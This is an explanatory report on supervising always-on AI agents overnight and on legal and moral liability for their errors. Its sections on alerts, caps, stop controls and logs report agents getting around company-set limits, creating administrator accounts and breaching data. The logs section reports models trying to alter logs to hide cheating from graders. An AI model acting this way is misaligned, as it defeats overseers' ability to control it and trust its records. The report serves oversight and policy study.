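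In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review, including a new AI regulator and mandatory reporting within a set time. The length of that period is still unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that legislation is due in 2027.

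A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the 29 days after discovery but not the 54 days before it. It could even discourage companies from searching old records for incidents. Under the review's partial solution, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Experts inside the companies might also shorten the time to discovery if they can see the records of agents' runs.

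### Alerts and on-call staff

A deployer can reduce exposure in several ways. The table compares them for the agent that takes 60 actions an hour over a weekend.

| Arrangement | Longest time an error can continue | Actions in that time | Irreversible at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks until Monday | 64 hours | 3,840 | 31 |
| Someone looks at noon on Saturday and Sunday | 24 hours | 1,440 | 12 |
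| The agent pauses after 12 hours without a check-in | 12 hours | 720 | 6 |
| Someone on call stops the agent within an hour | 1 hour | 60 | Fewer than 1 |
| A cap allows five irreversible actions a weekend | 64 hours | 3,840 | 5 |

An alert is easy to send, but it takes up someone's attention. Claude Code's automated check blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. If each such block paged a person, 3,840 harmless actions over a weekend would produce about 15 false alarms, or one every four hours. After a few, the person might assume that the next alarm is false too.

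Deployers can page people only for severe alerts and leave the rest for the morning, but OpenAI's experience in June shows that a serious problem can look routine. An alert can also go to an address that nobody is reading when it arrives, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

Keeping someone on call at home costs much less than staffing a night shift, although alerts can disrupt their sleep and the standby hours may count as working time. The person on call may also miss an alert. If each person answers within 15 minutes nine times out of ten, passing unanswered alerts to a second person cuts missed alerts from 10 percent to 1 percent. This assumes the two miss alerts independently, which isn't true if the same network failure silences both phones.

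Answering is also different from taking control. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks and other financial firms test the handover from agent to person directly. They would measure:

- whether the agent asks for help at the right moments
- how long the person takes to acknowledge the request
- how long the person takes to gain competent control
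- what information the agent passes on, and whether it preserves the state of its work
- what the agent does during the delay

For example, a clerk might acknowledge an alert after 5 minutes and need 40 more to work out what went wrong. An agent that keeps working at one action a minute takes 45 more actions in that time, while one that pauses when it sends the alert takes none.

The same draft, circulated for comment in September, argues that an agent with no human approval can be safer than one that relies on an unreliable person, as long as the agent can stop itself safely. This is convincing for night work, when the person may be asleep, but the draft is a proposal and doesn't report results from firms that have tried this approach.

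### Caps, pauses and staged actions

Caps limit the damage even if nobody notices an error. A deployer can cap how much money an agent spends, how many actions it takes in an hour or how long its credentials remain valid. However, the agent also stops if it reaches a cap on a busy night when nothing is wrong. Caps can also fail when each agent has its own. Twenty agents with a limit of £500 each can together spend £10,000, and if they share a faulty instruction, they may all make the same mistake. A spending cap does not limit free actions, such as reading files on a government portal.

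Another safeguard makes the agent pause unless a person checks in. Under the 12-hour rule in the table, an agent that nobody checked would be idle for 52 of the weekend's 64 hours. The person may also get into the habit of checking in without looking at anything, and the agent would then run as if the rule didn't exist.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause harm. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two systems might leave some records in neither. Hsu and colleagues therefore want agents that work without approval to have a tested safe state. Reaching it may involve saving important data and reversing recent changes as well as halting.

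Staging separates actions by whether they can be undone. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes. They rate drafting a memo as fully reversible, contacting a customer as hard to reverse and moving funds as irreversible. At night, the wholesaler's agent could prepare payments but leave them in a queue until the clerk arrives.

Someone then has to check the waiting items on Monday morning. At 10 minutes each, 31 items take about five hours, and some suppliers will have waited the whole weekend. Staging fails when a deployer puts an action in the wrong class. Reading, for example, can itself be a breach, as it was in the Medicare case, but it looks harmless. The twelve-class scale doesn't rate its reversibility because the scale ignores data leaks.

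### Stop controls and logs

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products in their index. They found no documented way to stop four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), although these run on their own. The researchers relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so some may have undocumented controls, and some documented controls may work badly.

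Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. People hesitate to use a control that stops every agent, since stopping a faulty invoice agent this way might also shut down customer support on a Saturday night. A control can also be out of reach, as when Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone.

Stopping an agent also does not remove what it leaves behind. After the July alert, OpenAI's responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A deployer needs to be able to cancel an agent's credentials as well as end its run.

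Logs let people work out afterwards what an agent did, but they don't stop errors. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it had kept records of past runs. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the July attack and says this took hours instead of days. A person who spent one minute on each event would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks.

Logs need protection as well as storage, because they may contain passwords and customers' details. They can also be hard to analyse. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in it, so it used an open model on its own machines.

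A log is also unreliable if the agent can change it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. The attempts it observed didn't affect the logs that the company's graders and monitors used, but they are a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't write to them.

Many deployers get much less information about what their agents do. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products provide detailed records of the agent's actions, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only warn users who reach a limit.

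### Limits set in advance

If nobody can follow an agent through the night, people can supervise it more before and after it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, being able to interrupt it, keeping records that others can audit, and human oversight. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. It notes that the evidence for the principles varies considerably, so wide agreement on them doesn't prove that they work.

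*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent answers messages and schedules meetings around the clock, handling dozens of items an hour. Having the leader approve each reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, but occasional reviews of general patterns would miss harms that become clear only later.

One suggestion is that a person delegating work to an agent set out her rules, values and limits before it starts, along with the conditions under which it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects a batch of its work and its stated reasons, then revises the instructions. She has to write her expectations down because the agent, unlike a human assistant, can't be relied on to pick up many of them through training and conversation.

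Supervising an agent through limits and periodic inspections can fail in four ways. The supervisor may set the wrong limits, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss the problem or catch it too late. If the agent handles 30 items an hour and the supervisor inspects its work once a week, it can handle up to 5,040 items between inspections. A badly worded rule that affected 1 percent of them would produce about 50 wrong replies before she could correct it.

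In OpenAI's incidents, the agents got around limits that the company had already set. Hsu and colleagues propose using software to make forbidden actions unavailable instead of relying on a written policy. That is safer, but the barriers around OpenAI's tests were also software. The company concluded that it needed several independent controls, so that one flaw could not defeat them all.

A deployer can also give an agent more freedom as it builds a good record. Hsu and colleagues propose a scheme in which the evidence about an agent can come from the firm's own documents, tests the firm has run, or tests by an independent assessor. Riskier agents would need stronger evidence.

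Deployers need a very long error-free record to learn much about rare errors. After n actions without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. To show that an agent gets fewer than one in a thousand irreversible actions wrong, a deployer would need about 3,000 such actions without an error. The example agent would take 260 days of continuous work to complete that many. Hsu and colleagues would treat a change of model as a reason to test again, so many agents would have to restart their record before it was long enough. Deployers can gather evidence faster through tests, especially if these include failing tools and people who answer late.

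### A named owner

All of these measures depend on someone who receives the alert, knows what the agent is for and has the authority to stop it. Hsu and colleagues propose that a named owner sign the description of each agent's permissions and controls. OpenAI's new procedures are meant to establish, among other things, who decides to pause an activity, who tells the affected parties and who allows work to resume. In June, whoever was on call had to make those decisions.

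Surveys suggest that many organisations have not made clear who is responsible for AI problems. In 2025, the software company Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and UK, and a third did not know whom to contact about an AI problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. The article also cites a 2025 Wharton report in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

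Neither survey asked whether each agent had an owner, so the true gap could be wider. A company with a chief AI officer may still have hundreds of agents without an owner because the employees who started them have changed jobs. Hsu and colleagues say that many financial firms struggle even to list the agents they use.

Naming an owner helps only if that person can act. For the wholesaler's invoice agent, the clerk would need a deputy for her holidays, and both would need a way to suspend the agent's account from a phone.

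## Who is liable in law when an agent errs

Someone other than an agent's named owner may have to pay for its mistakes, even if the owner can stop it at night. The agent itself cannot pay, because current law does not treat it as a legal person that can own money or be sued. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. In August 2026 a US appeals court called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

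Liability falls on people and organisations, and the type of claim determines which ones. Suppose a shop in Dublin prints customers' photos and uses an agent to answer email overnight. On Friday night the agent tells 200 customers that anyone who orders by Sunday can claim half the price back within 90 days. The shop has no such offer. Each customer spends €100, so the promised refunds come to €10,000. On Sunday night the agent deletes the same customers' accounts, including their order records and stored photo albums.

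| Claim | Usual defendant | What the customer must prove | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The shop | A binding promise that the shop broke | The customer knew it was a mistake |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The shop | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss | The shop took reasonable care |
| Negligence | The shop, the developer or an employee | A duty of care, a failure to meet it, and damage that resulted | Reasonable care, or harm nobody could foresee |
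| Data protection (EU) | The shop | A breach of the GDPR and damage that resulted | The shop was in no way responsible |
| Product liability (EU) | The agent's developer | A defect that caused injury, property damage or loss of private data | The defect arose later, outside the developer's control |
| Employer's liability for staff | The shop | A wrongful act by an employee at work | The employee did nothing wrong, or acted outside the job |

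Customers can combine these claims but cannot recover the same loss twice. The details vary between countries.

### When an automated promise is binding

Legislators dealt with part of this question before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A law-firm article on Mondaq therefore raises the question of when an owner's delegation and an agent's later conduct together amount to consent.

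UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, sets out rules that countries can copy into their own law. The parties can agree in advance how to attribute an automated action. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. Factors in identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the example, these all point to the shop, even if another company runs the software. The shop can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

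The model law also contains an optional exception. The customer can't rely on the agent's action if two conditions are both met:

- the shop could not reasonably have expected the action
- the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it

Half-price offers are common, so customers could probably rely on this one. If the agent had promised €5,000 back on a €100 order, customers should have realised that something was wrong.

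The first condition can be hard for a deployer to meet once its agent has a record of mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that Anthropic tested by having it run an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, gave away a PlayStation 5. The recipient could hardly have thought that the owner planned to give away the console. But after the earlier discounts, the owner could reasonably have expected more giveaways, so the exception might not apply.

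UNCITRAL left open how courts should decide what a party "knew" when no person took part. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault had caused automated trades to go through at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. That test suits a program with fixed rules better than a language model, whose replies nobody writes in advance.

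Timing also matters in common-law countries such as Ireland, where a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return. The 200 customers placed orders in response to the offer. Their contract claim would have been weaker if the agent had promised refunds on orders they had already paid for.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a mistaken automated promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page that excluded claims made after travel.

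The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, because customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms, but that defence failed because the airline didn't supply a copy.

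Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal described this as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". That phrase is often attributed to the airline itself, for example in a BBC report quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for California's legislators.

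Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal in effect made Air Canada honour the chatbot's promise by awarding Moffatt the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The Dublin customers could make a similar claim if the offer persuaded them to order. A customer who would have ordered anyway would find it hard to prove that the false statement caused a loss, but might still have a claim in contract.

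*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a limited guide to liability for agents. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, and it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal never considered how much testing or supervision would have been enough. The chatbot only gave information, whereas the shop's agent also deleted accounts.

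### Reasonable supervision when nobody is watching

For the deleted albums, customers could sue in negligence. They would not have to show that someone should have watched every action, only that the shop failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Irish and English courts weigh similar factors without a formula.

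Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that the agent wrongly deletes many accounts, causing €100,000 of harm. The expected harm is €2,000 a year. Holding all deletions until someone checks them in the morning might cost €500 a year, so reasonable care would require the shop to do it. Keeping a person on duty at all hours takes 4.2 full-time staff, or €168,000 a year at €40,000 each, so reasonable care would not require that. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but this example suggests that the shop could more easily defend leaving the agent unattended than letting it delete accounts immediately.

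A clerk's approval of each deletion may not protect the shop from liability either. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 percent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A customer could argue that a shop aware of such results should not have relied on approval alone. An ignored alert would be stronger evidence against the shop, because it would show that someone could have foreseen the harm.

Customers could also sue the developer for careless design or testing, but much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, calls the question of responsibility unsettled in the United States and suggests asking which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm.

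The kind of loss can also make a claim difficult. Negligence law mainly covers injury and damage to property, and claims for purely financial loss often fail unless the defendant made a careless statement, as in *Moffatt*. Legal systems differ on whether deleted photos count as damaged property.

EU customers have a more direct route to compensation because the records contained personal data. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation if they show that a breach of the regulation caused them financial or emotional harm. The shop escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't meet this test just by blaming someone who acted under its authority, so blaming its software probably wouldn't work either.

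A company must also report the accidental loss of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk. If the shop discovers the deletions at nine on Monday morning, it has until nine on Thursday morning to report them.

### Blaming the agent

In California, the shop could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, because Assembly Bill 316 removed that defence on January 1, 2026. The rule, in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI alleged to have caused the harm. UNCITRAL's model law has a comparable rule that using an automated system does not in itself excuse breaking the law.

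AB 316 does not make deployers liable for every error. The customer still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault. The shop could therefore present evidence that the developer released a faulty update on Friday afternoon.

The statute probably changed few outcomes, since legislative staff found no case in which a defendant had won by blaming an autonomous AI. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. An amendment in September 2025 clarified that other defences remained available.

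The law remains somewhat uncertain because a company can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. When an agent chooses its own steps, the two arguments may rely on much the same evidence, and courts will have to separate them.

### The Perplexity ruling

The main 2026 court ruling on agents concerns access to computers, not compensation for mistakes. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit held that the user, not the developer, had accessed Amazon's site. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* interprets the ruling to mean that a developer isn't automatically responsible for its agent's activity, even if it sends the agent instructions during the task.

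That reading is correct for the anti-hacking laws but shouldn't be extended much further. The judges wrote that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort law, which covers negligence. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost.

If the developer did not access the site, users may be more exposed to liability. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. The judges interpreted the law narrowly partly because they were concerned that Amazon's theory could expose users to criminal liability. But they noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Someone who sends an agent to a website overnight could therefore break the site's terms without seeing it happen.

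### Defective software under the new EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, under which it was disputed whether software counted as a product.

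The new directive settles that dispute by counting software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is usually the agent's developer, but the maker of a defective component, which may include the language model, can also be liable. The shop could count as a manufacturer too if it substantially modified the agent or sold it under its own name.

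The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. This leads to different results for the shop's customers:

- A parent who lost family photos could claim the cost of recovering them.
- A wedding photographer who stored clients' pictures there could not, because the data was professional.
- A customer whose album the shop restored free of charge from a backup would probably have no material loss to claim.
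- Nobody could claim the €50 refund under the directive, because it is a purely financial loss.

Customers would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that deleted albums without being asked would probably count as defective. If a clerk had told it to delete every account with no orders before Friday, the developer could argue that the agent had worked properly. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely to be true.

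Under the 1985 directive, manufacturers could usually escape liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when they released the product. They can no longer use that defence if the defect comes from an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This matters for an agent whose developer can change the underlying model at any time. If a Friday update caused the Sunday deletions, the developer could not use the original version's safety as a defence.

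Member states can still allow a defence that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. Developers may argue that nobody could have predicted a particular action by a language model. It is unclear whether this argument will work when the general problem of agents deleting things without permission is already well known.

American law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The case was at an early stage, and the judge did not decide whether the design was defective.

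### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, but it does not itself entitle customers to compensation. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. A customer-service agent that processes refunds would become high-risk if it were part of credit or insurance decisions. Otherwise, its main obligation under the Act is transparency, which means customers must be able to tell they are dealing with AI.

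The photo shop's agent would therefore fall outside the two articles most relevant to night work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
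- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment delayed them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Breaking them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

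Neither article requires someone to watch a system every minute, so a recruitment agent could probably work overnight. But if it rejected applicants at 3 a.m. while its only trained overseer was asleep, the deployer would have to show that a person could still intervene effectively, perhaps by holding rejections until morning.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. But an agent can gain new tools or change its behaviour after the deployer has assessed it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. On that view, no one could legally use such an agent without keeping detailed records.

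### The employee who started the agent

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if management was not at fault. If a clerk told the agent to "clean up old accounts" without checking what it would delete, the shop would have to compensate customers for her negligence. The customers could sue her too, but the shop is more likely to have the money or insurance to pay them.

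A rule against using agents might not protect the shop from liability. Courts have long held employers liable when staff do their assigned work in a forbidden way, so a clerk who secretly used an agent to answer customers would probably still be acting in the course of her job. An employer may not be liable when an employee deliberately causes harm for personal reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data because of a grudge.

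Vicarious liability requires a wrongful act by a person. If the clerk gave sensible instructions and the agent ignored them, she may have done nothing wrong, and the agent isn't an employee whose conduct the shop must answer for. Gardhouse and colleagues cite several legal scholars who have explored applying employer liability to AI by analogy. Until courts or legislators adopt that idea, customers would have to claim that the shop itself was negligent or use another claim in the table.

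The employee may also face discipline. An article in the National Law Review advises US employers to tell staff that responsibility for an agent's mistakes falls on the employee who deployed it. This advice concerns workplace policy, not liability to customers. The article also warns that an agent with a company email address and signature might be able to bind the employer, for example by promising a worker leave.

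Employers in the United States can lawfully dismiss most private-sector workers without a good reason. In Britain and Ireland, employees protected against unfair dismissal can challenge a dismissal, and the employer must show that it had fair grounds and acted reasonably. A shop that had trained the clerk and told her to test deletion commands would have a much better case than one that gave her more work to check than anyone could review. The legal outcome would not settle whether she was morally to blame.

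### Vendor contracts and insurance

After paying the customers, the shop may try to recover the money from the developer. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance-industry report's finding that standard vendor contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees. The claim is second-hand, but such limits are common in business software contracts.

Suppose the refunds cost the shop €10,000 and the deleted records €30,000. If the shop pays €300 a month for the agent, it could recover at most €3,600 under such a limit. It would bear the other €36,400, or 91 percent of the loss, even if the developer was entirely at fault.

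The limit applies only between the shop and the developer. A customer who never agreed to it can still sue the developer for the full loss, and under the EU product directive, manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to injured people. The shop could try to protect itself with a notice that the assistant's offers aren't binding until a person confirms them, but EU law on unfair terms restricts how far such a notice can reduce consumers' rights.

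Larger deployers can negotiate terms. According to Goryachev, buyers now ask for kill switches, audit trails and advance notice of model changes. These reduce the chance of a loss and provide evidence if one occurs. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

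Insurance could cover what the developer doesn't pay, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A shop whose policy has such an exclusion might not be covered for its agent's mistakes, even though the same policy would cover a comparable mistake by a clerk. Businesses can also buy specialist cover, such as the policies for AI failures that the insurance firm Armilla has offered since 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

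A deployer that replaces night staff with an agent should first check the wording of its insurance policy. An exclusion for "generative AI" might not apply to an older rule-based system that made the same error.

### Is existing law enough?

Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expects responsibility for agents generally to fall on the company and its people through the law of agency, tort and contract. There is a good case for relying on existing law, because these rules apply whatever technology a company uses and courts can adapt them as they learn how agents fail. The photo shop could hardly avoid the refunds, and EU customers who lost records could already turn to the GDPR.

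A stricter liability rule for agents alone could also encourage worse choices. Suppose a night agent deleted 5 accounts a year by mistake and a tired employee deleted 20. If the shop were liable for all of the agent's mistakes but only for the employee's careless ones, it might choose to keep the employee.

The case for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, is that some harm remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence law gives people a reason to be careful but little reason to do less of a risky activity. Suppose the shop saves €20 each night it runs the agent, while the agent causes an average of €30 of harm to other people even with reasonable precautions. Under negligence law, the shop would run the agent every night because it would not have to pay for the harm. If it were strictly liable, it would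 lose €10 a night, so it would switch the agent off. This argument is particularly relevant to always-on agents because running them for longer costs their owners little.

In 2020, the European Parliament recommended making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and requiring them to buy insurance, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The European Commission instead proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault, then withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive introduces strict liability for developers of defective software, but not for deployers that use sound software in a risky way.

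Compulsory insurance would help victims when a deployer is liable but can't pay. Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars is one model. The insurer compensates the victim first and can then reclaim the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to establish whether the software or the owner caused the crash. Car insurers can use long accident records to set prices, but insurers have little comparable data on agents. If cover were compulsory while many insurers excluded AI, small firms might be unable to use agents legally.

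Registering agents could help people find out whom to sue. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a register for advanced robots and asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous ones. By 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Giving an agent that status would do little for victims unless the agent also had money or insurance, and could let the company behind the agent avoid paying.

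Registering every agent would be difficult because one person can start several in an afternoon and delete them by evening. It would be simpler to register the companies that run agents, especially if each agent had to carry an identifier linked to its deployer.

The case for new rules is strongest for outsiders who have no contract with anyone involved. The photo shop's customers know which shop to sue and have its email as evidence. The stranger whose Pilates booking an agent cancelled apparently received no explanation, and would have had to find out that an agent was responsible before making a claim. Even a complete register would help only if the gym's booking system recorded which agent cancelled the booking.

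## Whether delegation changes blame and felt responsibility

A court can order a company to pay for an agent's mistake even if nobody there deserves blame. Blame usually also requires that a person had enough control to prevent the harm and knew, or could have found out, the relevant facts.

Continuous delegation weakens a supervisor's control over an agent's actions and her knowledge of them. Suppose a wholesaler's agent manages standing orders. At 3 a.m. it misreads a small dairy's note about a holiday closure as the end of the contract and cancels that morning's delivery. The dairy has already bottled the milk and loses £2,000. The clerk who supervises the agent is asleep, so she can't stop the cancellation and doesn't learn of it until eight.

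She was in a better position at five the previous afternoon, when she may have been able to withdraw the agent's permission to cancel orders and may have known that it sometimes misreads messages. Much of the disagreement about blame is about whether this earlier, more general control and knowledge are enough to justify it.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody has enough control over some learning machines to take responsibility for what they do. His reasoning runs as follows:

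1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control and knew enough about.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control of it. She is responsible for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules and has to make some mistakes in order to learn. Its manufacturer can't predict what it will do, so no manual can describe it fully.
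4. Often nobody can supervise the machine closely, because it is too fast or complex, or because paying an expert to watch it would defeat its purpose.
5. Society needs such machines and will not give them up.
6. Some harms will therefore have no person who can fairly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting and the company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

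Parts of the argument fit always-on agents well. Matthias noted that a software agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. The third step fits less well, because most language models' parameters don't change while a customer uses them. But their behaviour is still hard to predict, because no manual can list what a model will do with every email it might receive.

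The argument's claim about how much a person needs to know is more doubtful. Matthias thought statistics didn't help, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out an error. But people often deserve blame for taking a general risk, as a driver does when she looks at her phone without knowing which pedestrian she might hit. If the clerk knows that the agent misreads one message in a hundred and handles 50 a night, she can expect a mistake about every second night. That seems like enough knowledge to blame her for letting it cancel orders immediately, if she could have stopped it from doing so.

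The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version is easier to defend because the clerk had some control over the agent, though none at 3 a.m.

### Testing the replies on a sleeping supervisor

The simplest reply to Matthias is that someone chose to delegate. On this view, being asleep doesn't excuse the clerk, just as slow reactions don't excuse a drunk driver, because the relevant decision came earlier. This is convincing if she let the agent cancel orders after seeing it make a similar mistake, but it fails if her manager made that choice and she had no say. The choice to delegate also can't be enough for blame on its own, because then anyone who used a tool would deserve blame for every accident with it.

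Several people can also share responsibility. Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person more responsible doesn't make the others less so. The person who directs an agent and the company that provides it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. In their scheme, the person answers for badly chosen limits or careless inspection, and the provider answers if the system misapplies sound limits or the agent doesn't follow them. Neither can escape responsibility simply by blaming the other, but if both took reasonable care, there is still nobody to blame.

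For such cases, Baum and colleagues propose strict moral answerability, under which someone whose role includes guarding against a type of harm must explain herself to the people affected, even if she did nothing wrong. She may be able to justify her decisions, or admit a shortcoming and show why she doesn't deserve blame for it. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. The clerk had no such opportunity while she slept. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The clerk could have required a delay before cancellations, so she owes the dairy an explanation even if her decision not to require one was reasonable.

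The replies lead to different results depending on what happened before the night:

| Before the cancellation | Who seems to deserve blame | Who still owes the dairy an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk allowed cancellations despite an earlier mistake | The clerk | The clerk and the wholesaler |
| The manager allowed them over the clerk's objection | The manager | The manager and the wholesaler |
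| The developer released an update without testing it | The developer | The developer and the wholesaler |
| Everyone took reasonable care | Nobody | The wholesaler, and perhaps the developer |

Only the last row leaves a gap in blame, and such gaps are not new. Matthias pointed out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Always-on agents could make such cases more common because they act so often without supervision.

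Strict answerability guarantees the dairy an explanation but doesn't settle who pays the £2,000. Baum and colleagues also designed their account for a single person directing an agent, not for an organisation, so it doesn't cover how the wholesaler and its clerk should divide the duty to answer.

### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the automated system and the organisations behind it.

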